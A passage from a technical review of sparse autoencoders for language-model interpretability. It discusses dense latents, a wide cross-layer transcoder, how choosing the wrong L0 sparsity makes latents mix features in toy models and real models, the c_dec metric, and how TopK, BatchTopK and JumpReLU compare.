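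An SAE can also cover the plane with more than two pairs of latents. Two pairs without a threshold reconstruct the plane exactly, with two latents active on every token and each latent firing on half of all tokens. If 20 latents are instead spaced 18 degrees apart and only the best-aligned one fires, as in TopK with k = 1, each latent fires on 5% of tokens. L0 falls from 2 to 1, and the reconstruction misses only 0.8% of the variance.

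This second SAE has no dense latents, yet deleting the plane would remove all 20 of its latents. So the deletion experiment can't show whether representing a plane requires dense latents or a particular SAE just happens to use them. Fixed thresholds are less suited to dividing a plane among many latents, because a strong activation also exceeds the thresholds of neighbouring latents.

Dorrell finds the same tendency in very wide SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. As the width grows, the best dictionary divides the data more finely, until each direction from the origin that occurs in the data has its own latent. A dense variable on its own still gives an antipodal pair of latents, because a line has only two such directions. But in a language model, many other signals vary at the same time, and a wide SAE could use them to divide a dense signal into rarer combinations.

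### The densest features of a very wide transcoder

In an April 2025 research note, Anthropic examined which features still fire very often at a much larger width. It used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, the equivalent of latents. A cross-layer transcoder predicts MLP outputs instead of reconstructing its input. Two researchers inspected the ten features that fire most often and found plausible interpretations for six.

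Many of the ten relate to tokenization or grammar, including features for content words, line breaks and commas, and one for tokens that are unlikely to end a sentence. The researchers had expected a transcoder this wide to split dense features into sparser ones, so they were surprised to find any interpretable dense features. Because training had not split these, they suspect that the other four also have a function. Their interpretations are informal, and the note gives no firing frequencies, so we can't compare its count of dense features with an SAE's. Still, having many spare latents does not seem to be enough to make training split every frequent signal.

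The ten features do not form antipodal pairs. The decoder directions of the features for content words, line breaks and commas have a cosine similarity of about 0.5. The two features with the most nearly opposite meanings, one for tokens unlikely to end a sentence and one for possible ends of sentences or clauses, have a similarity of −0.14, compared with −1 for an exact antipodal pair.

The different training tasks may explain why the transcoder lacks antipodal pairs. SAE latents are non-negative, so an SAE needs two of them to reconstruct both sides of a direction in its input. A transcoder instead predicts the output of the MLP blocks, and opposite conditions in the input need not have opposite effects on that output. However, the note compares only decoder directions, while the score that Sun and colleagues use also includes the encoder. The transcoder and the SAEs also come from different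 language models. If the difference holds up, dense signals appear under both training tasks, but antipodal pairs appear only when a model with non-negative latents has to reconstruct its own input.

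## What happens to the latents when the chosen sparsity is wrong?

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so researchers choose an SAE's mean L0 largely by habit or trial and error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on artificial data, for which the right L0 is known. They found that setting L0 too low and setting it too high both damage the latents, but in different ways.

### Two toy models

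In both toy models, each feature is a direction perpendicular to all the others and has its own firing probability and strength. An activation vector is the sum of the features present, and the true L0 is the average number present. Most of the SAEs use BatchTopK, which allows any target L0, even a fractional one.

The smaller model has five features in 20 dimensions. Each is present on 40% of samples, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for features 1 to 4 each took on part of feature 0's direction, even though training started from the correct solution. When the correlation was −0.4, these latents took on a negative part of feature 0's direction, and with no correlation, the latents did not mix features. Mixing increased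 as L0 fell, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features.

The larger model has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and firing probabilities that fall from 34.5% to 5%. Its true L0 is 11. The stated probabilities add up to only 9.9, so the procedure for correlating the features probably raises their rates a little. With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned every feature. At 5, every latent mixed several features, and the latents for frequent features were the worst. At 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed several features.

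*L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a blog post about a similar model with 20 features, adds that too high an L0 damages the latents for rare features more than those for common ones. It explains that spare latents allow several ways to reconstruct the data perfectly, so the loss does not favour the correct one. Training on two reconstruction errors together, one with too few active latents and one with too many, recovered all the features when the two were balanced correctly. Multi-TopK, which Gao and colleagues introduced for a different reason, also combines reconstruction errors from two different numbers of active latents.

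### Why reconstruction error rewards mixing

In the larger model, the trained SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73. An SAE with the correct directions and the same L0 had an error of 4.88, so minimizing the error favored incorrect directions.

A small example from the paper's proof shows how this happens. Two perpendicular features have strength 1. Only the first is present on 40% of samples, both are present on another 40%, and neither on the remaining 20%. The SAE has two latents but can use only one at a time, and the first latent fires if there is a tie. The last row is not in the paper but follows the same rules:

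| First latent | Second latent | Mean squared error | Firing frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 and 0 |
| 60:40 mixture of features 1 and 2 | Feature 2 | 0.154 | 0.8 and 0 |
| Feature 1 | Equal mixture of both | 0 | 0.4 and 0.4 |

The features' true frequencies are 0.8 and 0.4, and no row matches them. The second row differs from the first in a latent's direction but not in how often it fires, while the third row changes both.

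The SAE in the last row reconstructs perfectly only because the features' strengths never vary. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove that if the strengths vary enough and the directions don't overlap too much, an SAE-like dictionary needs at least as many active latents as the largest number of features that occur together to reconstruct the data exactly. With fewer active latents, some error remains, and mixing can reduce it.

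Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general result for TopK SAEs that have no offsets and use the same directions in the encoder and decoder. Suppose that on some samples latent i fires while feature j is present but its own latent misses the cut. Turning latent i towards feature j by a small amount ε reduces the error on those samples in proportion to ε. The harm on other samples grows only with ε², so a small enough turn always helps. The slope of the average error at ε = 0 is

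−2 P(A) E[mᵢmⱼ | A]

where A is the set of samples on which this happens, and mᵢ and mⱼ are the strengths of the two features. Whenever some samples contain more than k features, the correct SAE is therefore not even a local minimum of the error.

The theorem doesn't quite match the experiments. It only requires features to occur together sometimes, but the trained SAE did not mix uncorrelated features. Its formula always favours positive mixing because strengths are positive, but the trained SAEs mixed negatively correlated features with a negative sign. Both differences probably arise because the theorem leaves out the offsets. A decoder offset can supply the average amount of feature j that the SAE leaves out. Turning latent i towards feature j then helps only if more than the average amount is missing when latent i fires, and turning it away helps if less is missing.

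Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0. In the larger toy model, the correct SAE has higher reconstruction error than the trained one at every L0 below 11. Much of the evidence that one sparsity rule is better than another comes from these plots, so some of the apparent gains could come from more effective mixing.

### What mixing does to firing frequencies

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured the latents' directions but not how often the latents fire. Their appendices report encoder offsets and thresholds without frequency histograms, so the effect on the histogram mostly has to be inferred.

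A wrong L0 always shifts the mean firing frequency, because that mean is L0 divided by width. In the larger model, the true mean is 22%, but the SAE with an L0 of 5 has a mean of 10% and the SAE with an L0 of 18 has a mean of 36%. On average, latents in the first SAE fire less than half as often as they should, and this would be true even if their directions were correct.

The effect on a single latent depends on its threshold. In the five-feature model, features 0 and 1 are both present on 25.6% of samples, and each is present without the other on 14.4%. Suppose that both have strength 1 and that latent 1 has a direction made of two parts feature 1 and one part feature 0. Its pre-activation is 0.45 when only feature 0 is present, 0.89 when only feature 1 is, and 1.34 when both are:

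| Threshold | Latent 1 fires when | Firing frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | either feature is present | 54.4% |
| 0.6 | feature 1 is present | 40% |
| 1.0 | both features are present | 25.6% |

A mixed latent can therefore fire more often than its feature, less often, or equally often, so a latent with the correct firing rate may still have the wrong direction.

*SynthSAEBench* comes closer to measuring frequencies, because it compares when each latent fires with when the best-matching true feature is present. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. Both have the same numerator, so for any one latent

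latent's frequency / feature's frequency = recall / precision

For example, a latent with a recall of 0.6 and a precision of 0.9 fires two thirds as often as its feature. As L0 rose from 15 to 45, average recall rose and average precision fell, so latents tended to fire more often relative to their features, and a larger share of their firings were false. The best average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.88 for any SAE at any L0, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained directly on the known features.

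At the lowest L0, *SynthSAEBench* also found more BatchTopK latents that counted as dead. They still fired occasionally, but at rates far below the cut-off. Setting L0 too low can therefore add latents at the far left of the histogram that don't correspond to equally rare features, even with an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents.

The firing rates in the toy models are also far higher than those of most latents in real SAEs. Even the rarest of the 50 features is present on 5% of samples, and about 40 of them would count as dense.

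### Can training find the true L0?

Training doesn't change k in a TopK or BatchTopK SAE, so if k is set to 5 when the true L0 is 11, it stays at 5. With an L1 penalty or JumpReLU, the SAE's L0 depends on the data as well as the sparsity coefficient.

In the larger toy model of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, JumpReLU SAEs trained with Anthropic's recipe stayed near the true L0 over a wide range of coefficients. L1 SAEs tend to do this more consistently in toy models.

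A possible explanation comes from the one-latent formulas. Suppose every feature has strength 1 when present and 0 when absent. An L0 penalty keeps all the true firings as long as its threshold √λ is below 1, and an L1 penalty does so as long as λ/2 is below 1. Within the range for either penalty, changing λ doesn't change the firings, so L0 stays the same. This depends on a clear gap between the strengths of present and absent features. In a language model, weak firings and interference from other directions probably fill much of that gap.

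The results of *SynthSAEBench*, whose features overlap and vary in strength, fit this explanation. The benchmark adjusted the coefficient automatically during training and could bring L1 and JumpReLU SAEs to L0 values from 15 to 45, although the true L0 was 34. Its JumpReLU SAEs use the original recipe, so this doesn't show whether the L0 of Anthropic's would be harder to move from the true value on the same data.

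Whether training approaches the true L0 from above or below also matters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs whose L0 moved gradually to 11 and stayed there for the last 5,000 steps. The SAE that started at 20 learned the correct features, but the one that started at 2 still had many incorrect latents at the end, probably because the mixtures it learned early were a local minimum. Anthropic's recipe approaches from above, since about 10,000 latents are active on each token at the start. If the sparsity coefficient then pushes L0 too low, raising it later may not fix the latents.

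### Looking for the right L0 in a language model

Without known features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the decoder. If many latents contain part of the same frequent feature, their directions become more alike. The metric is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents:

c_dec = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs i < j

In the larger toy model, c_dec was lowest at the true L0. The minimum stayed close to the true L0 when the 50 features were placed in 40 dimensions, which forced them to overlap. For an SAE with only 25 latents, the minimum was at an L0 of about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most frequent features were present at once on average. The right L0 therefore depends on the SAE's width as well as on the activations. This may be why *SynthSAEBench*, which trains SAEs with 4,096 latents on data with 16,384 features, found that an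 L0 of 25 worked well for most of them even though the true L0 was 34.

They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B. For Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum. For Gemma, c_dec was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, with its minimum somewhere in that range. In both models, c_dec began to rise sharply as L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing, which tests how well simple classifiers can detect a concept from a few latents, also worked best near that L0.

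An L0 of 200 at this width means an average firing frequency of 0.6%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that most public SAEs with a listed L0 have an L0 below 100, and concluded that L0 is usually too low. The right value may differ between models, layers and widths, so we can't judge every SAE against a single figure. The 2024 comparison of firing rates on Gemma 2 9B also used SAEs with an L0 below 100. If the right value for that model is similar, the bump of dense latents and the shoulder in those histograms both come from SAEs in the range where mixing is worst.

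The evidence for 200 is suggestive at best. If the true features were perpendicular, a correct SAE would have a c_dec of zero, but nobody knows how much a language model's true features overlap. The metric can also miss mixing that affects only some latents. For example, if a tenth of the latents each had a component of 0.3 along the same feature, the similarity within that group would be around 0.09, but the average over all pairs would rise by less than 0.001. That rise is small compared with the average absolute similarity of random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, which is about 0.017.

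Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend c_dec more for ruling out a clearly wrong L0, especially one that is too low, than for finding the best L0. They also tried to minimise c_dec automatically during training, which worked well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models, partly because the curve is very flat near the minimum.

Sparse probing is an imperfect check too. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets was the most reliable SAE benchmark tested. It distinguished SAEs with different designs and L0 values but was poor at distinguishing variants of one design. When its classifiers used 16 latents, the best-scoring of four similar SAEs was different for each of three training seeds. Sparse probing can probably distinguish an L0 of 20 from one of 200, but the exact L0 at which scores peak is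 less certain.

A high probing score doesn't guarantee correct features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose encoder or decoder directions stayed random, or whose decoder directions stayed close to random. These baselines scored 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs.

### JumpReLU and BatchTopK at high L0

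On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, c_dec increased much less for JumpReLU than for BatchTopK as L0 rose well past 200. JumpReLU also had better probing scores at high L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that both results occur because JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, so each can stay near its best firing point even when the overall L0 is wrong.

Their threshold measurements offer some support. BatchTopK's single threshold falls as L0 rises, as it must to let more pre-activations through if their values stay the same. JumpReLU's average threshold rises instead, but its encoder offsets rise too, which could explain how more latents fire despite the higher thresholds. JumpReLU's thresholds also become more spread out, as expected if latents need different thresholds.

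But the two kinds of SAE also have different losses. Training JumpReLU SAEs with one shared threshold and the same loss would show how much the separate thresholds contribute. *SynthSAEBench* found the two rules nearly equal, but its highest L0 was only about a third above the true value, so it didn't test the range where they differ on Gemma.

JumpReLU's separate thresholds can't reduce the total number of surplus firings at a given L0. If most JumpReLU latents stay near their correct rates, a minority must fire far too often, and the frequency histogram would have more latents at its high-frequency end. Under BatchTopK, the surplus might be spread over more latents. Frequency histograms of these SAEs would test this, but the paper doesn't include any.

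### Correct sparsity, wrong latents

Even with the correct L0, an SAE can fail to recover the true features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, each present on 0.625% of samples, for a true L0 of 20. They gave every SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so the mean firing frequency should also have been correct. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, but BatchTopK and JumpReLU recovered almost none. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

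The features here are much more crowded than in the toy models where BatchTopK learned every feature, which may explain the apparent contradiction. The closest neighbour of a typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.35, compared with 0.15 in *SynthSAEBench* and zero in the main experiments of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit, which leaves training less room for alternative solutions. TopK succeeded even though the true number of features per sample varies, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, which might be expected to favour a flexible count. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their BatchTopK findings to apply to TopK as well, but they did not test it separately, and this result casts doubt on that expectation.

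In a second dataset, feature frequencies ranged from about one in 300,000 to 6%. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK and JumpReLU recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Each SAE had as many latents as there were features, so most of the BatchTopK and JumpReLU latents matched no feature closely, and their firing rates in a histogram are not the frequencies of true features.

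Peng and colleagues also predict that, with a suitable number of active latents, wider SAEs recover more features, starting with the most common. Their simulations suggest that this number matters but leaves "some flexibility". When they trained SAEs on two text-embedding models, about 70% of the latents in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every wider SAE, up to 131,072 latents. If the theory holds for language-model activations, the common latents in a histogram are more likely than the rare ones to represent true features. Even then, a latent with the right direction may fire at the wrong frequency, because frequency also depends on the threshold.
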